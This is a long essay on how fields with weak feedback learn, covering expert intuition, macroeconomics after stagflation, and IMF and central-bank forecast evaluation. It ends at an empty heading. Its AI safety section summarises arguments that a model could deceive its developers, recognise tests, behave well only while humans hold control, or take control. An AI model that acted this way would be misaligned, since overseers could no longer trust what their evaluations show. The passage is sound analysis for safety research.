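# How fields with weak feedback learn: macroeconomics, counterterrorism, nuclear deterrence and the lessons for AI safety

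## Why some fields get little feedback from the world

A field has weak feedback when the results of its policies come too rarely, too late or too mixed with other causes to show whether the policies worked. Macroeconomists, counterterrorism officials, nuclear strategists and researchers trying to make advanced artificial intelligence (AI) safe all face this problem, but they still have to act. A central bank must set an interest rate even while its economists disagree about what the last change did, and a state with nuclear weapons needs a plan for a kind of war that nobody has fought.

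Weather forecasters, by contrast, get quick and clear feedback. A forecaster who puts the chance of rain tomorrow at 70 per cent finds out tomorrow whether it rained. After a few hundred forecasts, she can also check whether it rained on about seven in ten of the days she gave that figure, and adjust if it did not. Her forecast also does not affect the weather, an advantage the psychologist Robin Hogarth pointed out in a passage quoted in *Is teaching a 'wicked' game?* (Didau, 2015). Hogarth compared her with an emergency room doctor, who acts on his own diagnosis and so partly causes what he sees next. The doctor also seldom finds out how the patient fared in the longer run.

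### Five obstacles

Some outcomes are too rare to learn from. Firefighters see plenty of house fires, but hardly any of them will have fought a fire in a skyscraper with unexpected damage to the heat shielding of its supports (Kahneman and Klein, 2009, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*). Suppose a disaster has a 2 per cent chance of happening in any year, and a new policy, if it works, cuts that to 1 per cent. Twenty years without a disaster would follow about 82 per cent of the time if the policy works and about 67 per cent of the time if it does nothing. Someone who initially gave the policy a 50 per cent chance of working would, after those twenty years, raise that to only 55 per cent. This is partly why an unbroken run of peace is weaker evidence for nuclear deterrence than it looks.

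Feedback can also be weak because outcomes arrive too late to help, even when they are common. Leaded petrol made engines run more smoothly, but its harm to people took decades to show. The alignment researcher John Wentworth uses this example in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022). He notes that a test would have had to run for decades at large scale to reveal the problem, and that this is more or less what happened.

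Other outcomes arrive on time but have several possible causes. *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) describes a hypothetical personnel manager who hires only applicants with high scores on a test. The firm gives the new recruits excellent mentors, they do well, and the manager credits the test. To check this, the manager would need the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the policy. But nobody at the firm will see how the recruits would have done without mentors, or how the rejected applicants would have done with them.

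Sometimes the evidence exists but somebody is hiding it. *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* (2022), a post on Holden Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes, gives the example of Lance Armstrong, who won the Tour de France seven times in a row. Testers caught many of his rivals using banned drugs in those years, and he seemed unusually clean. More than five years after his last win, investigators concluded that he had been doping over the course of his career and had run a sophisticated operation to conceal it. The post also describes how Volkswagen programmed engines to switch on their emissions controls only during laboratory tests. On the road, the engines emitted up to 40 times more nitrogen oxide. Armstrong concealed what he was doing, but Volkswagen's engines did run clean during the tests. Even an honest and accurate measurement can therefore mislead because of reactivity, the tendency of those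 being studied, governed or tested to change their behaviour in response.

Fields that cannot observe the outcome they care about usually measure a proxy instead. A police force, for example, cannot count the crimes it prevented, so it counts the crimes people report. That number falls if the police prevent crime, but also if they discourage people from reporting it, and the public cannot tell from the number alone which happened.

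### When to trust experience

People in these fields tend to have long careers and firm opinions, which raises the question of how much their experience is worth. Gary Klein and Daniel Kahneman approached this question from opposite sides. Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions in seconds, usually by considering a single option. Kahneman had spent his career studying errors of judgment, beginning with his own. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, he assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell how each would turn out. Statistics from the officer school showed that the assessments were close to worthless as predictions, but he still felt certain about each new candidate.

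Kahneman and Klein expected to disagree about expert intuition but mostly agreed. They concluded that it deserves trust only under two conditions. First, the environment must be regular enough to contain valid cues, which are noticeable signs with a stable relationship to what happens next. Second, the person must have had an adequate opportunity to learn those cues through long practice with rapid, unequivocal feedback. Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some could spot a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive, though at first they could not explain how. Stock traders don't meet the first condition, because any public information that reliably predicted a share's price would already have moved it.

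The expert's confidence is a poor guide in either case. It tends to depend on how consistent the evidence is, and weak evidence that repeats the same information is very consistent.

Kahneman and Klein argue that many professionals are skilled at only part of their job. Weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail. Intelligence analysts may know a great deal about a conflict and get ample feedback on their short-term judgments, but feedback on their long-term failures is "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous". Being good at short-term judgments makes them more confident in their long-term ones. Kahneman and Klein describe warfare and poker as uncertain but regular enough for skill to improve the odds. That seems right for soldiers who have fought several campaigns, but it offers little reassurance about a nuclear exchange, because nobody has had any practice at fighting one.

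The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that experienced experts predicted long-range political events no better than untrained newspaper readers did. Kahneman and Klein infer that the task is impossible because large historical developments are too complex to forecast. The finding does not establish this. Even in a predictable world, experts might forecast badly if nobody had ever scored their forecasts, because they would lack the feedback they need to learn. Which explanation is right matters in practice because an institution can start scoring forecasts, even though it cannot make history more regular.

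Hogarth (2002), in *Deciding analytically or trusting your intuition*, distinguishes kind learning environments from wicked ones. People receive accurate and timely feedback in a kind environment, but in a wicked one the feedback is missing or misleading, and they can grow confident in responses that are quite wrong. His standard example is a New York hospital doctor of the early twentieth century who was known for diagnosing typhoid before the symptoms appeared. The doctor felt each patient's tongue before making his prediction, because he believed it held the clue. He was always right because he didn't wash his hands between patients and so gave them typhoid.

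More experience would only have made this doctor surer of himself, and Hogarth and colleagues later offered an explanation. They compare the setting in which people learn with the setting in which they apply the lesson. If the two differ only by random noise, the environment still counts as kind and a larger sample helps, but a larger sample may not help at all if the mismatch is systematic. For example, a personnel manager never observes the work of low-scoring applicants, because the firm didn't hire them. This is a selection effect, a distortion that arises because the cases we see are not a fair sample of all cases. A systematic mismatch can also arise when conditions change, as when the local university lowers its standards and the manager goes on using a hiring rule that was sound for earlier applicants.

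A decision can also prevent people from getting the evidence that would have corrected it. Managers who drop a new process after one bad result never learn whether its results would have improved. A government that keeps to one doctrine (a settled belief about what works, built into an institution's plans and routines) for forty years also can't observe how those years would have gone without it.

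### Learning from few events

Organisations with little history still try to learn from it. One way is to get more out of each event, as March, Sproull and Tamuz (1991) explain in *Learning from samples of one or fewer*, a classic of organisation theory. An accident counts as a single case in a table of accidents, but it contains hundreds of decisions, warnings and conversations, and investigators can learn from each of them. The danger is that the events organisations choose to study may not be typical. The paper describes how they focus on critical incidents, which may become critical through their place in the course of history, their place in the development of a belief, or their power as metaphors, and none of these makes an incident typical. It also describes a bias towards optimism, in that the short-run lessons of a decision tend to be more reinforcing than the long-run ones.

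Fields can also learn from near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not, which are more common than disasters. Aviation and nuclear power have searched near misses for signs of coming accidents for a relatively long time, while hospitals and blood banks started later, according to the National Academies' *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004). But near misses are ambiguous. When two aircraft pass too close, the incident shows both that a collision could happen and that the crews avoided one, and an airline that wants reassurance can focus on the second.

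An organisation with no history to learn from can simulate some. In Klein's "premortem", a modest version of this, a team imagines before a project starts that the plan has ended in disaster, and each member takes two minutes to write down why. People find more faults in a plan when they are told its failure is certain, and the exercise gives doubters a reason to speak. More elaborate simulations let people experience many outcomes in a row. Hogarth and Soyer did this with probability problems that people typically get wrong, and found that participants' judgments became quite accurate. But the experimenters knew the true odds and built the simulation from them. If the designer of a simulated war or financial crisis has misunderstood how real ones work, the players will learn the same mistakes.

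### The problem in AI safety

AI developers get good feedback on much of their work. They can test whether a system transcribes speech correctly or uses toxic language, and change it if the test goes badly. They can't learn in the same way about the outcome that worries safety researchers most, in which AI systems gain control at humanity's expense, because it has never happened and nobody can run it as a trial.

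Engineers usually try a design, see what goes wrong, and repeat until it works. Wentworth argues that where people can see the problems with AI and iterate on them, they will probably fix them, or at least avoid making them worse. He concludes that the worlds in which AI kills everyone are mostly ones where this loop broke down, and that research should concentrate on those. His argument is about where catastrophe is most likely and includes no estimate of how often the loop will break down, so a reader could accept it and still think catastrophe improbable.

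Two ways the feedback loop can break were already familiar. AI capabilities might jump so suddenly that developers have to get the first system past the jump right on the first try, or a system might behave well in order to deceive its developers. Wentworth spends more time on more ordinary failures. In one example, a software executive pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The developers stop reporting errors, so the dashboard improves but customers are no better off. He thinks reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's outputs and developers train it to produce what the raters liked, has the same structure. In his view, it fixes some problems and makes the rest harder to see. In another example, someone asks an AI for a cheap fusion generator, gets one that works as advertised, and never thinks to ask whether it could also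 be used to make a bomb.

Wentworth considers the objection that companies reward people for hiding problems all the time and humanity is still around. He answers that humanity was hard to wipe out with twentieth-century capabilities. That seems fair, but it is also a concession that hidden problems did come to light in the past, often through disasters small enough for others to learn from. His case depends on the next disaster being too large for anyone to learn from it.

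Karnofsky wishes that AI safety were like car safety. Crash tests give engineers a fairly good idea of what a real crash would do, and if they miss something, the worst case tends to be a handful of accidents and a recall. On Cold Takes, he gives four reasons why a good test result could mean less for an AI system. He names one after Lance Armstrong. If developers change how they train a model and then catch it deceiving them less often, it may have become more honest, better at deceiving, or better at judging when it would get caught. He names another after King Lear, whose daughters flattered him until he gave up his power. A model may likewise behave well while humans control it and differently once they do not, and it may recognise when it is being tested. Karnofsky guesses that road tests helped to expose Volkswagen's emissions cheating, but nobody should give an AI system a real opportunity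 to take over to see what it does.

His other two reasons concern the gap between the systems researchers can study and the ones they worry about. In 2022 he compared safety research to studying human medicine on mice, because few models then showed any sign of deceiving their supervisors. Researchers have since observed such behaviour in experiments and can study it directly, so that comparison is out of date. He also worried that systems far more capable than humans would be as hard to prepare for as a first contact with extraterrestrials, and that worry still applies. In the terms Hogarth and colleagues use, people will have to apply lessons from one setting in another that may contain things the first did not.

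Some critics say the pessimistic case confuses having to get alignment right on the first attempt that really matters with being unable to learn anything beforehand. The first may be true, but developers can still build small models with known faults and try to fix them. They can also set standards for understanding a model's inner workings that present methods fail to meet, and see whether new methods do better. There may not even be a single critical attempt, only a series of systems each somewhat more dangerous than the last. These critics still see a serious problem, but they attribute more of it to institutions. Nothing forces a company to pass these tests before it builds the next system, and the results will not show for certain which experiments resemble the real danger.

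How well the lessons transfer is still disputed. A method can pass every test researchers have devised and still fail on a system with capabilities the tested systems lacked. Developers have some control over the size of this gap in capability, because they decide how much capability to add before they stop and test again.

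## Stagflation and the fall of the Phillips-curve consensus

In the 1960s many American economists believed that a government could lower unemployment by accepting somewhat higher inflation. About a century of British data seemed to support them. Then, in the 1970s, inflation and unemployment rose together, which became known as stagflation, and the belief in a lasting trade-off collapsed. Economists had new figures for both every month, but the older figures came mostly from years in which nobody was trying to exploit the trade-off, and they poorly predicted what would happen when somebody did.

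### From a British curve to an American menu

The New Zealand economist A. W. Phillips published the original curve in 1958. Robert Gordon, in *The History of the Phillips Curve*, recounts how Phillips compared British wage growth with unemployment and fitted this formula to the years from 1861 to 1913, with both rates in per cent:

wage growth = −0.90 + 9.64 × unemployment^(−1.39)

The formula gives no wage growth at 5.5 per cent unemployment, about 1.8 per cent at 2.5 per cent unemployment, and nearly 9 per cent at 1 per cent. Firms can pay a little more each year without raising prices if productivity is growing, so Phillips concluded that unemployment of roughly 2.5 per cent would keep prices stable. The curve also closely matched wage growth in most years after 1913, which he had not used to fit it. The main exceptions were 1951 and 1952, after a devaluation of the pound had made imports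 more expensive. Phillips drew no conclusions about policy.

In *Analytical Aspects of Anti-Inflation Policy*, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology economists Samuelson and Solow (1960) looked for a Phillips curve in American data and described it as a menu of combinations of inflation and unemployment. They estimated that stable prices in the 1950s required unemployment of 5 to 6 per cent, compared with about 3 per cent before the war, so the American curve had already moved once. QuantEcon's *The Rise and Fall of U.S. Inflation*, an online lecture based on a book by the economist Thomas Sargent, quotes their warning that it would be wrong to expect the menu to "maintain its same shape in the longer run". The warning was vaguer than it now looks. As Gordon points out, their example was an economy with high unemployment, and they did not work out how a long period of low unemployment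 would affect people's expectations.

They also acknowledged how little the data could show. Economists could not run controlled experiments on inflation, and the historical record might not contain enough variation to make up for it. If prices rose after wages did, unions might have pushed them up. But a burst of government spending would produce the same sequence if wages respond quickly to the demand for labour and firms raise prices only when their costs rise.

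President Kennedy's advisers, including Solow, argued that the previous administration had chosen too much unemployment. The tax cuts they recommended took effect in 1964 and 1965, and spending on the Vietnam War then added to demand. Unemployment fell from 5.5 per cent in late 1963 to about 3.5 per cent. Inflation rose from under 2 per cent in 1963 to 5.5 per cent in 1970 and exceeded the leading modellers' forecasts year after year.

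The modellers still believed in the trade-off. In their 1978 polemic *After Keynesian Macroeconomics*, Robert Lucas and Sargent recall that in 1970 the leading econometric models (large systems of equations fitted to past data) predicted that sustained inflation of 4 per cent would go with unemployment below 4 per cent. This prediction was central to the modellers' recommendation to expand the economy deliberately. Lucas and Sargent concede that the models' advice can't be blamed for the erratic policy of the following decade. But policy was inflationary on average, so according to the models unemployment should have been the lowest of any decade since the 1940s, when in fact it was the highest since the 1930s.

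The usual story may overstate how widely economists held the doctrine. Forder, in *Economists on Samuelson and Solow on the Phillips curve*, reviewed what economists wrote about the 1960 paper during that decade and found that they did not read it as advocating inflation. So it seems wrong to blame the policy on a single paper. But some economists did hold the belief, since a good deal of research in the late 1960s and early 1970s was meant to show that the trade-off was permanent.

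### Friedman's and Phelps's objection

Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps had each explained in the late 1960s why the trade-off would not last. Their objection fits in one line:

inflation = expected inflation − a × (unemployment − natural rate)

The natural rate is the unemployment rate at which inflation matches what people expected, and the coefficient a measures how strongly inflation responds when unemployment departs from that rate. Expected inflation belongs in the equation because workers who expect prices to rise by 5 per cent need a 5 per cent raise to maintain their purchasing power, and employers who expect to charge 5 per cent more can afford to pay it.

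Suppose that a is 0.5, inflation is 2 per cent, and everyone expects this year's inflation to match last year's. The government then holds unemployment one point below the natural rate. Inflation is 2.5 per cent in the first year, 3 per cent in the second and 7 per cent in the tenth, while unemployment stays only one point below the natural rate throughout. If the government then lets unemployment return to the natural rate, inflation stays at 7 per cent, because people have come to expect it. To get inflation back to 2 per cent, the government would have to keep unemployment one point above the natural rate for ten years, or two points above it for five.

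Defenders of the trade-off thought they could test this by estimating how much of last year's inflation carried over into this year's. If half of it did, the same one-point cut in unemployment would eventually raise inflation by one point and no further. If nine-tenths did, it would eventually raise inflation by five points. Inflation would keep rising without limit only if all of it carried over. Many studies put the figure well below one, and the defenders concluded that the trade-off was permanent. The estimates rose gradually as data from the late 1960s were added, and by 1972 they had reached one.

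Sargent showed that the test had never been able to settle the question. The estimate combined how far expected inflation feeds into actual inflation with how far people base their expectations on past inflation. For much of American history before 1950, high inflation in one year did little to predict inflation in the next, so sensible people would not have expected it to continue. The estimate would therefore have come out below one even if no lasting trade-off existed. Gordon later found the pattern that Sargent's argument implies, with the carry-over from past inflation rising from 0.40 in 1892–1929 to 0.60 in 1929–53 and 1.06 in 1954–80. People began to expect inflation to last when it became persistent, so the evidence against the doctrine appeared largely because governments had acted on something like it.

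### The Lucas critique

Lucas turned this into a general argument in 1976. In his summary, quoted in *Reacting to the Lucas Critique* by Goutsmedt, Pinzón-Fuchs and colleagues, an econometric model describes how people make decisions, and the best decision depends partly on what the government is doing, so a change in policy will change the model's equations. Sargent illustrated the point with football, where players would behave differently if the offside rule changed. Someone who had studied only matches played under the old rule could not tell from them how teams would play under the new one.

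The equation above shows why a model can forecast well and still be a poor guide to policy. Imagine that inflation has hovered around 2 per cent for twenty years, and that people expect 2 per cent whatever happened last year. An economist who fits a line to those years will find that each point of unemployment below the natural rate goes with half a point more inflation. The line will forecast well for as long as policy stays the same. Now suppose the government uses it to set policy and holds unemployment two points below the natural rate, expecting inflation of 3 per cent. It gets 3 per cent in the first year. But people soon notice that inflation no longer averages 2 per cent and raise their expectations, and inflation climbs above what the line predicted. The economist estimated the line correctly, but it depended on people expecting 2 per cent inflation, which they did only under the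 old policy.

Lucas and Sargent distinguished forecasting from choosing a policy. Forecasting is sophisticated extrapolation, which works if old patterns continue. Choosing a policy requires knowing which patterns would survive the change, and economists cannot infer that from a close fit to past data. Lucas and Sargent added that their own early models fitted the data about as well as the Keynesian ones, despite having opposite implications for policy. The forecasting record was also less impressive than it looked, because forecasters routinely adjusted their equations by hand when the results began to drift from the actual figures.

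Lucas's argument shows that a change in policy can undermine a model, but not how much any particular change will. Older Keynesians such as Franco Modigliani accepted the logic but asked for evidence, and younger ones looked for it. Alan Blinder estimated simple inflation equations for 1955–87 and found no statistically significant break. Olivier Blanchard studied the period after October 1979, when the Federal Reserve (the Fed, the American central bank) under Paul Volcker switched to controlling the money supply and tightened policy sharply. He found that the Phillips curve in one large commercial model barely shifted, at least until 1982, although the relation between short-term and long-term interest rates did shift.

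These are fair tests, but they did not end the argument. Bennett McCallum replied that people change their behaviour only if they believe a new policy will last, and that they may not have believed Volcker. He may well be right, but his reply makes the critique hard to refute, because a stable curve can always be attributed to disbelief unless somebody measures what the public believed. King and Watson (1994), in *The post-war U.S. Phillips curve*, found a break that Blinder had not, estimating that the long-run trade-off had roughly halved after 1970.

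### A policy that confirms its own mistake

A government using a false model may not notice the error, even though Lucas's argument might suggest that inflation or unemployment will soon depart from the model's predictions. Sargent explained why in his 1999 book, *The Conquest of American Inflation*. In a self-confirming equilibrium, the government's policy generates data that agree with its false model, so the government never has a reason to change either the policy or the model.

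In a hypothetical economy, the natural rate of unemployment is 5 per cent, and each point of unexpected inflation lowers unemployment by two points. The government dislikes inflation and unemployment equally and tries to minimise the sum of their squares. It has settled on inflation of 10 per cent, but the public expects this, so the inflation does not lower unemployment below 5 per cent.

The government aims for 10 per cent inflation but can't control it perfectly. When inflation comes out at 11 per cent, unemployment is 3 per cent, and when it comes out at 9 per cent, unemployment is 7 per cent. Officials draw a line through these points and conclude that each extra point of inflation lowers unemployment by two points. Extending the line implies that ending inflation would push unemployment to 25 per cent. Given that belief, 10 per cent inflation is the best compromise, so the government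 keeps to it, and next year's figures fall on the same line. But if the public believed a promise of zero inflation, unemployment would stay at 5 per cent.

A cautious trial would not expose the error. If the government cut inflation to 9 per cent without warning, unemployment would rise to 7 per cent, exactly as its model predicted. To discover the error, the government would have to hold inflation down until expectations followed, but its model would give it strong reason to stop before then. It would be in a similar position to the managers Hogarth and colleagues describe, who drop a new process after one bad result, except that it could point to years of accurate predictions.

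Sargent's model allows an escape from high inflation. If officials suspect that the economy is changing, they will give recent data more weight than old data. A chance run of figures can then lead them to estimate that inflation brings little lasting benefit. When they reduce inflation, expectations also fall, and the new data strengthen that estimate. According to QuantEcon, this can produce a sudden fall in inflation like Volcker's without a large shock or a change in the officials' methods. The escape is temporary, because the same process of estimation eventually draws the government back towards high inflation.

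### The Keynesian reply

Keynesians had a simpler explanation for the 1970s. Harvests failed, the dollar lost value, and after October 1973 the price of oil soared. A jump in the cost of fuel or food raises prices directly. It also leaves households with less to spend on everything else, so firms cut production and jobs. Inflation and unemployment can then rise together even if nobody's expectations about policy have changed.

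Gordon and Phelps each developed theories of this kind, and in 1977 Gordon added a term for supply shocks to the natural-rate equation. Lawrence Klein ran simulations on the Wharton model, one of the large models under attack. A change in government spending or taxes produced the usual trade-off between inflation and unemployment, but a rise in food or fuel prices raised both. Otto Eckstein tried seven scenarios on another model, including changes in monetary and fiscal policy. Only the energy-crisis scenario reproduced both the high inflation and the high unemployment.

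The simulations show that supply shocks could have caused stagflation. They are weaker evidence that the shocks did cause it, because they assume that the equations Lucas and Sargent were disputing are correct. The timing is also a problem, because American inflation had nearly tripled between 1963 and 1970, before the oil shock. One estimate, by economists using the Federal Reserve's model, attributed 15 per cent of the rise in consumer prices between 1971 and 1974 to the falling dollar and another 25 per cent to commodity prices, which leaves more than half to other causes. John Helliwell, who thought higher oil prices were an important source of stagflation, pointed out at the time that economists had not settled how much of the inflation had monetary causes, or why the price of oil had risen. Supply shocks probably explain why inflation and unemployment peaked together in the middle of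 the decade, but not why inflation was already so high when the shocks came.

Lucas and Sargent, on the other side, did not directly explain stagflation, according to *Stagflation and the crossroad in macroeconomics* (Goutsmedt, 2017). They delivered their polemic at a conference that the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston had called to discuss why high inflation and high unemployment persisted, yet their paper does not mention oil. They used the 1970s as evidence that the Keynesian models had failed, and argued for a different way of building models. It is therefore hard to maintain that economists moved to the new school because it explained the decade better.

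### What changed minds

One account holds that a better theory won, but the theory alone can't explain when policy changed. Friedman and Phelps made their prediction before the worst of the inflation, which is much more impressive than explaining it afterwards, and American economists accepted the natural rate quickly. The Fed's large model included the natural rate by 1974, but the decisive tightening came only in 1979.

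Economists also kept only part of the winning theory, accepting that the trade-off was temporary but dropping much of the reasoning behind that conclusion. Friedman, Phelps and Lucas all explained booms by saying that people mistake a general rise in prices for a rise in their own wage or in the price of what they sell. Critics replied that the government publishes a price index every month, so the mistake could hardly last for years. Benjamin Friedman of Harvard raised another objection at the Boston conference. A cobbler who sees the price of shoes rise before he learns that leather has gone up will make more shoes, but if he learns about leather first he will make fewer, and nobody had shown which usually happens. Lucas himself later gave up the view that monetary shocks drive the business cycle.

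In Sargent's alternative account, Fed officials never gave up the methods that Lucas had criticised. They kept re-estimating the Phillips curve, and as the estimated trade-off worsened, their procedures pointed to lower inflation. This explains why the change took so long. It also fits QuantEcon's report that the methods disappeared from academic research but flourished inside the Fed. But both accounts predict much the same rise and fall in inflation, and both assume that the natural-rate theory is true and set the oil shocks aside, so the inflation figures alone can't show which is right. Records of what officials believed when they voted would be better evidence.

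In Britain, the government changed its mind before most of the experts did. Hall (1993), in *Policy Paradigms, Social Learning, and the State*, argues that policymakers work within a paradigm, a framework of ideas that defines their goals, their instruments and what counts as a problem. He distinguishes three kinds of change: to the settings of an instrument, such as the tax rates in an annual budget, to the instruments themselves, and to the goals. British officials handled the first two reasonably well. In 1976, for example, after spending exceeded plans by billions of pounds, the Treasury introduced cash limits for government departments.

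The goals changed in a different way. Keynesian policymakers in the 1970s could neither foresee nor explain the simultaneous rise in inflation and unemployment, and they made several visible mistakes. In March 1974 the Treasury misjudged how higher oil prices would affect companies and supported raising their taxes, and by the autumn it had to offer them emergency relief. In 1976 an attempt to lower the pound slightly set off a run on the currency, which ended with help from the International Monetary Fund and deep spending cuts. Governments also tried to hold down pay through long negotiations with the unions, although much of the appeal of Keynesian policy had been that it managed the economy without interfering in individual wages. Members of Parliament forced the Treasury to release details of its secret model, and newspapers and City firms began to compete with the Treasury as sources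 of economic advice.

Monetarism, the doctrine that governments should control inflation by limiting the growth of the money supply, was the best-developed alternative to Keynesianism. British economists remained overwhelmingly Keynesian, but Margaret Thatcher and her allies saw that monetarism gave them new arguments for cutting public spending and weakening the unions. After they won the 1979 election, inflation replaced unemployment as the government's chief concern. Hall concludes that the failures discredited the old paradigm and that politics largely decided what replaced it.

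Evidence still played some part in the choice. A rival group of economists at Cambridge lost credibility when its predictions about the budget deficit and the balance of payments failed in 1975–76. The break was also more gradual than the change of government suggests. James Callaghan, the Labour prime minister, told his party in 1976 that the option of escaping recession by spending "no longer exists". That fits Pemberton and Oliver's objection, in *Learning and change in 20th-century British economic policy*, that a failed paradigm need not give way all at once and that battles among officials can matter as much as those among politicians.

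Hall's account is the most convincing of the three for Britain, because a shift in expert opinion can't explain a policy that most experts opposed. It fits the United States less well, because American economists did come to accept the natural rate, and Volcker tightened policy more than a year before Ronald Reagan won the 1980 election. Few Keynesians in either country changed their minds suddenly, and Lucas and Sargent did not expect them to. They observed that a theoretical framework is always more flexible than any set of equations, so its supporters can hope that the next model built on roughly the same ideas will do better.

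### What replaced the consensus

A narrower agreement replaced the Phillips-curve consensus. Most economists accepted that no government can hold unemployment below its natural rate for long without ever-rising inflation, and that a central bank should therefore aim for low inflation and try to convince the public that it will succeed. Strict monetarism lasted only a few years. By 1985 Thatcher's government had all but abandoned its money-growth targets, after its own officials concluded that the targets were unworkable.

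Economists disagreed about how the economy works. King and Watson describe two camps in the 1980s. One stopped studying the Phillips curve, while the other added supply shocks and a natural rate of unemployment to it and kept using it much as before. Both had some justification. King and Watson found that inflation and unemployment still moved in opposite directions over the business cycle, but that the long upward trends of the 1970s had hidden this. Using data from 1954 to 1992, they estimated how much a permanent one-point increase in inflation would reduce unemployment. The estimate was 0.71 points on traditional Keynesian assumptions, 0.29 on monetarist assumptions, and close to zero on the assumption that inflation has no immediate effect on unemployment. All three sets of assumptions fitted the data equally well.

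For a generation the new policy seemed to work, as inflation stayed low from the mid-1980s. It dipped below zero in the 2008 recession, when unemployment roughly tripled, but no lasting fall in prices followed. The Phillips curve kept changing, however. QuantEcon compares inflation with unemployment among white men aged 20 and over, a group chosen to reduce the effect of changes in the make-up of the workforce. An extra point of unemployment went with 0.43 points more inflation in 1960–83, 0.13 points more in 1984–2007, and 0.40 points less since 2008. The natural-rate theory can accommodate these changes, since it predicts a stable relation only between unemployment and unexpected inflation. But that makes the theory less useful to an official deciding how far to raise interest rates this month.

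American inflation reached 9.1 per cent in June 2022, after many forecasters expected the rise to be brief. It fell to 2.3 per cent by April 2025 but was back at 3.7 per cent in September 2026, and it has been above 2 per cent in every month since February 2021. People who think the better theory won can point out that inflation fell quickly once the Fed acted and that the public never came to expect high inflation in the long run, while those who prefer Sargent's alternative can reply that the Fed changed course only after the data had contradicted its model. Sargent hoped that the better theory had won, because his alternative implies that high inflation will eventually return.

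## How central banks and the IMF grade their own forecasts and policies

Central banks and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) publish economic forecasts several times a year and can later compare them with what happened. Few institutions that make large decisions with uncertain outcomes get such regular feedback. But the comparison shows only how well they predicted the economy, and they also need to know whether they chose the right policies.

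### Scoring a forecast

The Bank of England's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026) tests a decade of forecasts for accuracy, bias and efficiency. It measures accuracy by root mean squared error, the square root of the average squared error, which gives large misses extra weight. Bias is the average of the signed errors, which shows whether forecasts tend to be too high or too low. A forecast is efficient if nobody could have improved it with the information available at the time.

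Suppose a forecaster predicts 2 per cent inflation every year, and inflation alternates between 3 and 1 per cent. Her typical error is one percentage point, and she has no bias because her errors cancel out. But her forecasts are inefficient, since anyone who noticed the pattern could have predicted every year correctly. If inflation had been 3 per cent every year, her accuracy would have been the same, but she would have had a bias of one percentage point.

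The Bank's typical error for inflation a year ahead was 0.6 percentage points in 2015–19 and 3.7 percentage points in 2022–25. To find out how much of this was the Bank's fault, staff ran simpler models on the data available at each date and collected outside forecasts. Over the whole decade, the year-ahead errors of these alternatives ranged from about the same size as the Bank's to 20 per cent larger. This is good evidence that the Bank did no worse than its peers, but the comparison can't reveal a mistake they all made.

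A forecast's score also depends on when it is measured, because statisticians revise their figures. Since August 2021, the Bank's typical error in estimating current economic growth has been 0.5 percentage points against the first official estimates and 1.4 percentage points against the latest ones.

None of these tests shows whether the policy was right. The Bank's forecasts assume that interest rates will follow the path financial markets expect. Suppose the Bank forecasts 4 per cent inflation on that assumption, then raises rates faster than markets expected, and inflation turns out to be 2 per cent. The forecast was two points too high because the policy worked. A central bank could also correctly predict 6 per cent inflation and do nothing about it. The government in Sargent's model forecasts well for years while keeping inflation needlessly high. Bank of England staff rightly warn that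 their findings do not imply that policymakers set rates wrongly, given what they knew, but nor do the findings imply that policymakers set them correctly.

### Recessions that forecasters missed

In *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?*, An, Jalles and Loungani (2018) examined 153 recessions in 63 countries between 1992 and 2014, defining a recession as any year in which output fell. In April of the year before, private forecasters on average expected growth in 148 of the 153 cases, and the IMF expected it in 147. By October of the recession year, private forecasters still expected growth for that year in 35 cases and the IMF in 40. In the 1,153 country-years without a recession, private forecasters had predicted one the previous April only eight times.

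This poor record somewhat overstates the forecasters' failure. Output fell in about 12 per cent of the years studied. If a forecaster thinks the chance of a recession next year has risen to 30 per cent, growth is still more likely, so she will probably forecast growth if she gives a single figure. To grade her fairly, we would need to know how likely she thought a recession was.

Forecasters' revisions are better evidence of a fault. If forecasters made full use of each piece of news, one revision would not help predict the direction of the next. Instead they cut their forecasts in small steps, and the year was almost over by the time they caught up. They were also slow to recognise booms, so optimism can't be the whole explanation. An and colleagues suspect that forecasters lack the information or models they need, but leave the question open.

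### The IMF before the financial crisis

One of the IMF's main jobs is to warn its member countries of economic dangers. *IMF Performance in the Run-Up to the Financial and Economic Crisis* (2011) examined how well it did this in 2004–07. The report came from the Independent Evaluation Office, which is part of the IMF but operates independently of its management. The report assessed whether the IMF had noticed the risks that were building up and told its members about them. It did not fault the IMF for failing to predict the crisis or its timing.

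The IMF mostly failed to warn of the 2008 financial crisis. In April 2007 it forecast continued strong growth and judged that global risks had declined. It had praised light regulation in the United States and recommended the American and British approach to other rich countries. The assets of Iceland's banks grew from about 100 per cent of the country's annual output in 2003 to almost 1,000 per cent, yet in 2007 IMF staff described Iceland's medium-term prospects as "enviable".

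Some people inside the IMF did see the danger. In August 2005 its chief economist, Raghuram Rajan, warned that new financial products might be making the system riskier, and that a loss of confidence could freeze lending between banks. The IMF put the speech on its website, but the warning did not influence its work programme. The evaluators blamed groupthink (a close-knit group's tendency not to question its shared assumptions), deference to the central banks of rich countries, and poor incentives. Several senior staff felt that strong dissent could "ruin one's career", and staff saw no penalty for holding a conventional view that proved wrong.

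These explanations are plausible, but the evaluators already knew the outcome, and interviews after a failure at almost any large organisation would probably turn up complaints about conformity. IMF staff did check emerging economies regularly for weaknesses, a practice they began after the crises of the 1990s. In September 2007 they rated every emerging economy that later requested an IMF programme as having medium or high vulnerability. They did not run this check on rich countries, although some senior staff and board members had suggested it years earlier. Some senior staff said it would have been uncomfortable to tell those governments that they were on the list.

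So the IMF did better where it looked systematically and where its staff felt freer to criticise, though the comparison can't show which of these mattered more. In 2009 staff tried a new version of the check on rich countries, using data from 2006, and it picked out the United States, Britain and Iceland, but they had designed it after seeing the crisis. The record of missed recessions suggests that political pressure was not the main problem with the IMF's growth forecasts, because private forecasters, who had no member governments to please, did no better.

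The IMF (2011) broadly endorsed the recommendations and listed reforms already in progress, including the vulnerability check for rich countries and compulsory assessments of the most important financial systems. The Independent Evaluation Office was more cautious, noting that the IMF had seen the need for similar steps after earlier crises but had not carried out some of them.

### Greece and the fiscal multiplier

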